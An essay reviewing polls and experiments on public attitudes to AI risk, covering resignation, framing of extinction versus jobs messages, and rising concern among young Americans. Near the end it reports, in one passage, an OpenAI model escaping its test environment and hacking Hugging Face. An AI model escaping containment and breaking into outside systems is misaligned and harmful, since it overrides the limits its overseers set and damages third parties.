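Siebold and colleagues argue that AI resignation benefits the companies that sell AI. In their account, companies and the media describe AI as unstoppable, and people who already feel powerless find this easy to believe. These people keep using systems they distrust and stop demanding alternatives. AI then spreads, which makes the description look correct. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, they think a strategy of power like this can emerge from many separate decisions without anyone planning it.

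Their main example comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Executives there could answer calls for regulation by saying that if they slowed down, competitors would overtake them. This may well be true of a single company, since Google would carry on if OpenAI stopped alone. But it doesn't follow that no law or international agreement could stop both. Much of what makes inevitability stories persuasive is that they present something one group can't stop alone as something nobody can stop.

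Such stories may plausibly make people passive, but there is little evidence that they do. AI companies could benefit from resignation they didn't cause. The pupils had watched chatbots get much better in two or three years, and might have concluded that AI was unstoppable without being influenced by advertising. Critics of the industry can also spread resignation. When they tell a teenager that digital capitalism benefits even from her sense of resignation, they may not make her feel any more able to change things.

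Many adults don't treat chatbots as something they have to accept. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of Americans did not use them. Two thirds of these non-users, or about a third of all adults, thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Their most common major reason was lack of interest (60%), ahead of worries about personal information (54%). People can choose not to use chatbots, at least for now, but it is much harder to avoid the effects of other people using them, such as having fewer jobs to choose from.

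### How much control people think they have

In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, 57% said they had little or no control over whether companies and others use AI in their lives (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Another 30% thought they had some control, and 13% a lot.

Pew also asked whether people wanted more control, and 61% did, up from 55% in 2024. Over the same period, the share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21% and the share comfortable with the control they had fell from 19% to 17%, so most of the increase may have come from people who had been unsure.

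With these two questions we can estimate how many Americans fit Draper and Turow's definition, applied to AI instead of data. Since 57% felt they had little or no control and 61% wanted more, between 18% and 57% were in both groups. The true share is probably much higher than 18%, since people who feel they lack control are presumably more likely to want it.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, offered one explanation in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. She said that people chose to go online and to use smartphones, but they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. In a 1999 Pew poll, when only about 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% liked having access to so much information, and there was much less worry about its effect on society. The 2025 survey supports her point about noticing AI. Kennedy and colleagues report that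 76% thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

Controlling the AI in one's own life is different from influencing what companies build. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), almost half (49%) felt they had no say at all in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI, and another 30% felt they didn't have much. The table shows these answers alongside two from Pew's February survey about trust in the people who do have a say, and omits respondents who weren't sure.

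| Question | Poll | Little or none | Some | A lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over AI's use in your own life | Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Your say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI | Verasight, May 2026 | 78% | 14% | 7% |
| Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 67% | 20% | 5% |
| Confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 59% | 25% | 8% |

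More people felt powerless over AI's development than over its use in their own lives. Surprisingly, 7% felt they had very much of a say. Some of them may work in the industry, and others may count voting or choosing between products as having a say.

Verasight's question combines several things, though. A person might have some say over regulation, through elections, but none over development. Like the British "Scary Robots" survey, Verasight's does not compare AI with other subjects on which people might feel just as powerless.

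The share of Americans with no confidence at all in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 21% in August 2024 to 26% in February 2026, while confidence in companies hardly changed. Even so, in a survey the Annenberg Public Policy Center carried out in February and March 2026, 65%, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

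The University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), the report on that survey, opens by stressing the need to know whether people feel they influence AI's development, and presents itself as an overview of their willingness to engage with the science. But the published results include no figure for either. The closest figure is from the university's 2020 survey, in which 65% agreed that the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology, which doesn't show whether they felt they had one.

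In the 2025 results, 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% considered it that risky for themselves. This difference might discourage action, because people have less personal reason to act if the danger seems to fall mainly on others.

### Measuring dread

Some psychologists and doctors have tried to measure a deeper distress about AI. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) report in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* that 96% of their participants in Saudi Arabia were anxious about death in connection with AI, and 93% about life lacking meaning. They warn of a "potential psychological pandemic".

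Their evidence doesn't support such a dramatic conclusion. They recruited 300 people through social media in the second half of 2023, and three quarters of them were 30 or younger. They took a standard questionnaire of 13 yes-or-no statements on topics such as death, fate and guilt, and added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" to the start of each. Nobody answered the questionnaire without those words, so we can't tell how much of the anxiety was related to AI.

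The wording also makes some statements strange. One becomes, in effect, "In terms of recent AI development, I know life has meaning." The 82% who answered no were scored as anxious, but some of them may have meant that AI development is not how they know life has meaning. The headline percentages are high partly because each concern has two or three statements, and an anxious answer to any of them seems to have been enough to count. For death, 90% agreed that they often think about it and feel anxious, and 62% rejected a statement that they were prepared for it. The 96% appears to be everyone who gave at least one of these answers.

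Almost half the participants (48%) hadn't heard of recent AI such as ChatGPT. They scored 8.6 out of 13 on average, the same as people who had tried it. If the questionnaire measured dread of AI, the people who had never heard of ChatGPT should probably have scored lower. Participants who strongly feared losing their jobs to AI did score much higher than those who strongly disagreed that they might (9.4 against 5.9), but generally anxious people may worry more about both jobs and death.

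*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* has a better sample and calmer results. It presents answers from 3,270 German adults in January 2025, selected to match the population by sex, age and state. Scores could run from 21 to 147, and the average was 69.6, below the midpoint of 84. They varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32.6. Retired people were among the most anxious, although they don't face losing a job to AI. The scale covers fear of changes in one's own life, so it is a poor measure of worry about humanity. The Saudi and German scores aren't comparable.

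Neither questionnaire was designed to measure helplessness. Someone can be frightened and still feel able to act, or be resigned and no longer frightened. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs about AI, asked separately whether people feared for themselves or for society "because of AI", whether important areas of their lives felt uncontrollable, and whether they felt powerless. Respondents still had to judge for themselves how much of a feeling came from AI.

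### Are helpless people wrong?

Helplessness about AI could be a distortion, like a depressed person's belief that nothing will ever go well. It might come from stories that present AI as inevitable, or from general anxiety that has come to focus on AI, in which case better information should reduce it. It could also be a correct estimate of how little influence one person has. One American out of 340 million has almost no influence on what OpenAI builds, and a German 16-year-old couldn't vote in the 2025 federal election.

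The 78% of people in Verasight's survey who answered "none" or "not much" seem to be about right about how much influence one person has. Most people don't sit on a company's board, can't get a senator to return their calls and don't have technical skills that an AI lab needs. Their answer doesn't seem to be a mistake that more information would correct.

People can correctly predict that they will fail but misjudge why. The pupils who expected to break their own screen-time limits were right, but they blamed personal weakness. If Siebold and colleagues are right that the apps' design is largely responsible, the practical response is to change the design rather than try harder, and no pupil can change it alone.

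The clearest distortion is the step from "I can't stop AI" to "AI is inevitable". One person's lack of influence is no evidence that the world's governments, companies and voters can't stop it. AI resignation includes both beliefs, but the surveys mostly measure the first.

Even an accurate sense of having little influence doesn't settle whether to act. Suppose that 50,000 letters would raise the chance of a new safety law by five percentage points. On average, each letter would raise it by one in a million, so a woman who expects her letter to change nothing is almost certainly right. Now suppose that the law would cut every American's risk of dying in an AI disaster by 1 in 10,000. It would then save 34,000 lives on average, and her letter would be worth

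34,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.034 lives.

At that rate, about 30 letters save a life, which is a very good use of 15 hours. The letter does almost nothing for her own safety, since it lowers her risk of death by one in ten billion. These figures are invented, and the campaign might be far less effective. If it raised the law's chances by only 0.05 points, it would take about 3,000 letters to save a life. Whatever the exact numbers, having only a tiny influence gives a purely selfish person an excellent reason not to take part, but it is a much weaker reason for somebody who cares about strangers.

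### Acting alone and acting together

The two readings suggest different remedies. If people underestimate their own influence, campaigners should raise their sense of personal efficacy by correcting them, for instance with examples of politicians who changed their minds after hearing from voters. But if people already judge their influence about right, telling them that every voice matters will sound false, because it is more or less false. Campaigners would then need to raise collective efficacy, by giving people a reason to believe that a group could succeed and an easy way to join one.

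None of the polls in the table measures collective efficacy. Low confidence in the government roughly indicates weak collective efficacy, but people can distrust a government and still think that voters could force it to act. Some of the Alarmed Populists in Britain who signed petitions may have held both views.

People with high personal but low collective efficacy will probably look after themselves. They can retrain, choose a safer career or write their essays without a chatbot. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, cites an August 2025 survey in which 57% of workers saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat, so many of them presumably expect to cope.

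An essay in The Free Press follows this path from despair. The writer admits feeling hopeless because AI will soon be able to produce in moments the kind of book that took years to write, and asks why anyone would bother learning to draw or play the guitar. The writer then decides that if everyone else is giving up, this could be the best time to try. This is a sensible way to recover energy and might produce some good books, but it has no effect on what the AI companies do. In the extended parallel process model's terms, it relieves the fear by addressing a different, more personal danger.

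Collective efficacy can also discourage action, because a person who expects the group to win can leave the work to everyone else. One more letter seems unnecessary when 50,000 are certain to arrive. Writing also seems pointless to someone who expects nobody else to do it. People are most likely to write when they think the outcome is undecided and their contribution counts, or when they have friends who would notice that they hadn't, as members of trade unions and churches often do.

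Siebold and colleagues favour collective remedies too. They want schools to teach the economics and politics of AI alongside the technology, and to let pupils discuss their sense of helplessness together instead of treating it as a personal failing. They also want young people to have a real say in decisions about technology. They warn that people who feel powerless may turn to authoritarian politicians who promise to restore control. If so, resigned people might still be politically active.

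Of these proposals, a say in decisions would give students the most reason not to feel helpless, but it is also the hardest for a school to provide. If students spend a term studying the power of AI companies and then find that nobody in government or industry wants to hear from them, they will have learned that they were right to feel helpless.

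## What experiments show about framing, 2023 to 2026

Experiments can show whether hearing about AI's dangers makes people worry, because researchers decide at random who reads what. A poll can show only that worried people have heard more about the dangers. Since 2023, researchers have tested messages about extinction, present harms, benefits and safety measures on more than 15,000 people.

None of these experiments used messages that described AGI as thrilling to live through or impossible to stop. They used messages of hope and fear, so they test the claim about adventure only indirectly. Most measured people's opinions within minutes of their reading the material, and very few measured behavior.

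### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their view that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Their argument assumes that people who worry about extinction will worry less about biased software or deepfakes.

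Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that claim on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit Americans and, for the second experiment, some Britons. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact would be.

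The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not reliably fall, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points.

The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they would expect three or four false positives by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

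This is good evidence that individuals can add a worry without dropping another. But people can say on a rating scale that they are very concerned about everything at once, while a minister with limited time has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also draws this distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

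People in all the groups found present harms more likely than existential ones. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, as about the same as that of present harms. It is hard to believe that many people think human extinction would be no worse than widespread misinformation. The ten-point scale may have been too narrow to show the difference, or few of them may have pictured extinction literally.

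Hoes and Gilardi also included a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes, but in the article itself they report only results about beliefs.

### How far one text or talk can move people

Critics of the AI industry often object to describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a chatbot "thinks" or "hallucinates". They worry that this language makes people overestimate what AI can do, which might increase both hype and fear.

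Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found little sign of this. Between January and May 2026, they had Americans from Prolific read seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, the software that picks what to show people on sites such as YouTube. Half read a version that described AI in human terms, and half read a version that didn't. For example, one version referred to how language models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading. After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had a final sample of 815.

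Hou and colleagues compared how much each group's opinions changed. On 12 of 13 measures, including loss of human control and AI's effect on society, the evidence favoured no difference between the two kinds of language. On the other, it was inconclusive. A small effect could still build up over years of reading the news, and a single-session study couldn't detect that.

Another 97 of the 815 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI instead. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the reading had changed their answers than if it hadn't. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, but part of the drop may be because the questions on that topic differed before and after the reading. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans could lose control of AI. Reading the articles seems to have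 worsened people's opinion of AI more than it convinced them of the danger the articles warned about.

A talk by Nate Soares at Harvard University in March 2026 appears to have moved its audience further. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the book with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event, and report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

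The median exaggerates this change. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value, so when the median person moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", the median jumped by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

The audience was also unusual. People had come to hear about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and before anyone spoke, their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The Harvard question asked people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. The results also leave out half of the roughly 180 people who attended.

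There was no control group, but that matters less than usual, since few people's estimates of the chance of human extinction would rise on their own in an hour. A bigger problem is that people who have just listened to a speaker may want to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Perhaps the experts had already taken the arguments into account, or perhaps newcomers are easier to persuade because they don't yet know the objections, but the groups are too small to tell.

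Before the talk, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterward 96% did. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether respondents planned to do anything about the risk.

In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. The change was self-reported, however, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

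### Two kinds of hope

Hopeful messages about AI can be about the great benefits it will bring or about how people can prevent terrible harms. These two kinds of message seem to have quite different effects.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that Johanna, a student at the University of Oxford, ran for a master's dissertation. The 1,200 American participants read one of three articles or, in the control group, none. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The "fear" article covered only the risks, the "hope" article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed article moved from fear to hope.

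The fear article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, although the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. Those readers were also more confident that regulation would work, and people with more confidence were more likely to support it. These results fit Witte's model and the health research on response efficacy, in which a warning persuades people more when they believe the remedy will work.

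Readers of the fear and hope articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they intended to look for more information or start a conversation about the risks in the next six months. Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect". There was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

In the UK AI Compass, Diffusion tested how persuasive people find hope about AI's benefits. British adults listened to recordings of five messages and turned a dial as they listened to show how persuasive they found each one, from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral. Afterwards they gave each message a considered rating. The last column of the table gives the rating from the Alarmed Populists, the most worried of the six British mindsets.

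| Message | What it proposed, in brief | Dial after 10 seconds | Considered rating | Rating by Alarmed Populists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | AI companies must ask and pay before using people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 | 84 |
| Regulator | An independent body can test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 | 79 |
| Workers | Workers and unions get a say in how AI is used | 61.9 | 72.2 | 79 |
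| Growth | Britain leads the world in trusted AI, with clear rules | 62.5 | 67.1 | 61 |
| Long-term risk | Keep AI under human control and build safeguards now | 53.9 | Above 67.1 | 77 |

The growth message, the hopeful one, mentioned rules but named nobody who would make or enforce them. Of the five messages, it had the highest initial rating and the lowest rating after reflection. Diffusion writes that messages of this kind "collapsed on reflection", a strong phrase for a score that fell by three points among Alarmed Populists and four among the Uncertain Middle, and rose by ten among Market Optimists, the group most excited about AI. Reflection mostly widened the gap between the two ends of public opinion.

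Diffusion concludes that messages succeed when they name an actor, a concrete harm and a remedy. That is plausible, but five messages can't establish it, because they also differed in topic and in how angry they sounded. The dial rose most steeply in the test, by 11.6 points in eight seconds, when the copyright recording reached the words "that's not progress; it's robbery", and the insult might have caused that rise.

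The dial scores are also hard to interpret. Two groups' scores fell below 50 when the workers message described global corporations replacing British workers with AI. Diffusion treats this as a success, arguing that people were objecting to the prospect and not to the message. But it treats the low scores for long-term risk as a failure to engage people, when listeners may likewise have been objecting to the prospect of losing control of AI.

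The considered ratings avoid this problem, and the warning about long-term risk did better in them than the cheerful message about growth. Diffusion had no comparison group that heard nothing, so none of the ratings shows whether the recordings changed anyone's opinion of AI.

Messages about AI's benefits also did poorly in American focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes four sessions held in July and August 2026, in which people listened to scripts for and against AI safety rules. The script against the rules included promises of rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, and participants didn't believe many of them. They also didn't think of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for their children. However, Engagious calls this the "opposition" script, and an AI company might have written a better one.

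These results suggest that advertising AI's benefits is unlikely to make most people ignore the risks, because so many of them distrust the advertising. People who are already excited about AI may be an exception.

### The case for leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. They write that three years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement, and that the public would respond better to harms that affect their own lives, especially lost jobs and damage to children. They argue that public demand for action on those harms will push governments to pass rules that also reduce the larger risks.

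Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants to mobilise the public on AI. Their co-authors come from the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They don't dismiss the risk of extinction, and they recall in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But they suspect people in AI safety are unusual in this respect.

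Internet search data has been cited as evidence that the warnings failed. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and the lawsuit over a chatbot's part in it. This is decent evidence that wide news coverage of a warning doesn't automatically mobilise people. It is weaker evidence against the warning itself, because most people who support regulation never search for it, and nobody knows how a well-funded campaign about extinction would have done.

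Trippenbach and colleagues name three psychological barriers. The best known is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of our own death make us defensive, so we reject the message and hold on harder to what we already believe. A slogan like "everyone dies" would catch people's attention and then put them off.

But their own favourite example is a child who died. People in their focus groups repeatedly brought up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, another teenager, and messages about children did very well. If reminders of death put people off, these should have too. The health research also found that frightening messages usually persuade people somewhat, even when they offer no remedy. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 26% of people disagreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their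 most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. People might avoid a thought without noticing or admitting it, but those who say climate change is more urgent don't sound as if they can't bear to think about catastrophe.

Another barrier is that people misjudge exponential growth. Suppose an AI ability doubles every six months. Someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 in the first six months and expects it to keep rising by 1 every six months will predict 7 after three years, when the true figure is 64. Trippenbach and colleagues think this error makes scenarios of runaway progress feel unrealistic, so people dismiss them.

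People do underestimate exponential growth, but this bias doesn't seem to have made the public expect slow AI progress. In 2018, Americans expected machines to outperform people at most work decades sooner than AI researchers did. The bias would also make people underestimate how fast AI could take their jobs, so it is no reason to prefer jobs as a subject.

The remaining barrier, a lack of personal experience, is the most convincing. People remember and care about information more when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues consider an obvious counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion about nuclear war. They reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of their own cities.

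### What Seismic's numbers can support

Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in June 2025, roughly 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. People ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, which is why Trippenbach and colleagues want to link it to subjects voters already care about. Sixty percent of students worried that they would struggle to find work, and 69% of parents worried about a child developing a romantic relationship with an AI.

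Overall, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. Since everyday harms don't worry noticeably more people than loss of control does, the argument for putting everyday harms first has to depend on how strongly they motivate people.

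The researchers ran a separate test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. That theme was last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

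This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. If a message about jobs would persuade 6% of people to write to a politician and one about extinction would persuade 4%, the extinction message would rank last but still be worth using. It's also possible that none of the six themes has any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude that messages about existential risk are ineffective, because they had no control group and measured which message people picked on a screen, not whether they acted.

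People in their focus groups cared a lot about losing work to AI, but they rarely saw it as a reason for political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore get attention easily but lead people to retrain rather than act politically.

Seismic also sorted its respondents into 20 groups, using 15 questions that asked them to place themselves between two opposed statements. Seismic recommends two groups, "World Guardians" and "Tech-Positive Urbanites", as the best audiences, partly because they vote and take civic action more than most people. Because Seismic picked these groups partly for being active, their activity is not a finding in itself, but a group like the Tech-Positive Urbanites would have been hard to find if liking technology usually made people passive.

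### The case for saying it plainly

People who want to talk openly about extinction argue that most of the public has never properly heard the case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors funded efforts to persuade elite institutions for about a decade, and campaigners have only recently turned to social video. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, told the newspaper that "there's this massive awareness gap with the public". ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that reached 1.8 million views.

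View counts don't measure persuasion. *Paper Summary*, which describes an early study with American and Dutch participants, reports that people generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. But if Miotti is right, it is too early to say that the message has failed.

Others argue on moral grounds that if experts think everyone might die, people have a right to be told, and campaigners shouldn't decide for them that they can't handle it. Few people today wish they hadn't been told about climate change in the 1990s. A campaign that talks about jobs while its organisers are deeply worried about extinction also risks looking dishonest when people find out.

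There is also the practical argument that people who are afraid for their jobs may ask for retraining or unemployment benefits, which a government could provide without slowing the race to superhuman AI. Johanna's experiment weakly supports this, since the frightening article raised support for a pause the most.

How much this matters depends on the policy. In the first round of the Engagious sessions, people supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". A campaign for those measures could probably leave out extinction, but an international halt to superhuman AI would be hard to justify without mentioning it.

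Engagious also found that a real incident made catastrophe more believable than warnings from AI leaders did. In July 2026 its script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the warnings with the true story of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. According to the firm, they stopped regarding the future dangers as scaremongering.

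The comparison was uncontrolled, since different people attended the two rounds and the firm also changed other parts of the script. It published neither the number of participants nor their scores. Still, the story counters an objection raised in Diffusion's British focus groups a few months earlier, where one woman said of dangerous AI that "you can just turn it off". It also suggests a change to Trippenbach and colleagues' third barrier. The break-in at Hugging Face had nothing to do with the participants' own lives, so people may need an example that really happened more than one that involves them.

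The script that worked best in August began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the break-in and then catastrophe, and ended with the six measures. Both sides of the dispute could use it, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that raising either subject is unlikely to draw attention away from the other.

A fairly cheap experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would randomly assign people to a message about extinction, a message about jobs or no message, and count how many then wrote to a legislator. If 2% of the people who saw no message wrote, the experiment would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, or about 11,500 in total. That is not much more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

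### Sharing a warning and acting on it

The results of a climate experiment of this kind give reason not to judge a message by how far it spreads. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. They also measured effort with a tedious task in which participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for one tree for each page.

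One of the 11 messages was designed to make people feel bad about climate change. It increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other message, but people who saw it appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group. Three other messages also seemed to reduce tree planting, and none increased it.

The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so time, rather than gloom, may have put people off. People who have already spent a long time on a survey have less patience for the number search required to plant trees. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other messages increased tree planting, though some messages still reduced it. There was also limited room for improvement, because the project planted 333,333 trees, or between five and six per participant out of a possible eight.

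A follow-up, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,055 participants from six of the countries. They chose repeatedly between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes quickly for ten seconds to earn more money for a charity, which worked on either climate change or hunger. This removed the problem of time, since clicking took more effort than resting but no longer.

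This time the gloomy message helped slightly. People who saw it chose to work for the climate charity about 3% more often, relative to the hunger charity, than the control group did. It made no reliable difference to a second measure, a statistical estimate of how much each person's motivation fell as the work got harder. Two other approaches reliably helped on both measures. One made climate change feel close to people's own lives, and the other presented climate action as patriotic and as a way to protect their way of life.

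The success of messages that stressed nearness gives some support to Trippenbach and colleagues, although the same approach seemed to reduce tree planting in the larger trial. The gloomy message probably doesn't make people give up, which agrees with the health research. But even in the more favourable experiment, its effect on sharing was about four times its effect on effort. An organisation that chose its AI warnings by counting shares could easily end up with one that spreads widely but leads few people to act.

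## January to August 2026: young people sour on AI and opposition turns local

In 2021, Americans under 30 were less worried about AI than any older group, with 31% more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. By June 2026 the figure was 55%, the first time it had been a majority. Over the same years, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) gives the figures by age:

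| Year | More concerned, 18–29 | More concerned, 30–49 | More concerned, 50–64 | More concerned, 65+ | More excited, 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 25% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 19% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 17% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 19% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 14% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 11% |

The national total has hardly changed since 2023, largely because concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

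Young people's views seem to have shifted differently from the whole country's in 2023, when most of the new concern came from the middle group. Between 2024 and 2026, concern among under-30s rose by 16 points and excitement fell by eight, so the fall in excitement matches about half of the net rise in concern. Some of the rise may come from new people joining the age group, since anyone aged 18 to 22 in 2026 was too young for Pew's 2021 survey. But only about a sixth of the group was replaced between 2024 and 2026, so most of the recent rise probably reflects people changing their minds.

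### Are jobs the reason?

Young people have probably soured on AI because they expect it to take the jobs they were hoping to get. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Among under-30s, the share expecting fewer jobs rose faster, from 61% to 73%.

Young people's job fears grew over the same period as their concern about AI, but by too little to explain the whole rise in concern. Suppose concern is 40 points more common among young people who expect job losses than among those who don't. If another 12% of young people start to expect losses, concern should rise by about five points, but it rose by 16. Even if all the new pessimists had gone from untroubled to concerned, four of the 16 points would remain unexplained. Job fears could explain more if people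 who already expected losses in 2024 have since become more upset about them, which is quite likely for someone who has spent the two years applying for work.

Differences between age groups also suggest that expecting job losses does not by itself explain concern about AI. People aged 30 to 64 are as likely as the youngest adults to expect job losses, yet concern among those aged 50 to 64 has fallen by nine points since 2024. Americans over 65 are slightly less likely to expect losses but are the most concerned.

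Perhaps people care mostly about their own job prospects, which would explain why the young have become more worried than people in their fifties. A 22-year-old will be 42 at the end of Pew's 20-year period, while a 62-year-old will probably have retired long before. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of early 2026, 41% of employed adults were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, far fewer than expect job losses in general. Job prospects can't explain the worry of people who have already retired, so they probably account for much of the worry among the young and much less of it among everyone else.

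### Why British students look happier

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) gives a more cheerful picture of young people. It reports online surveys from April 2026 of 2,000 members of the British public, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 and 1,000 university students. Among students, 43% agreed that AI is positive for humanity and 32% disagreed, compared with 24% and 39% of the public. People aged 16 to 29 were also more hopeful than the public in some ways, with 46% excited about new job opportunities from AI, compared with 28% of the public.

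Worry about the economic impact of job losses was about equally common in all three groups, at 69% among both young people and the public and 68% among students. Students were more pessimistic than the public about entry-level jobs, with 62% expecting AI to replace more than a quarter of them within three years, compared with 44% of the public. People can evidently expect AI to seriously damage the graduate job market and still think it is good for humanity, which is another reason to doubt that job fears alone turned young Americans against AI.

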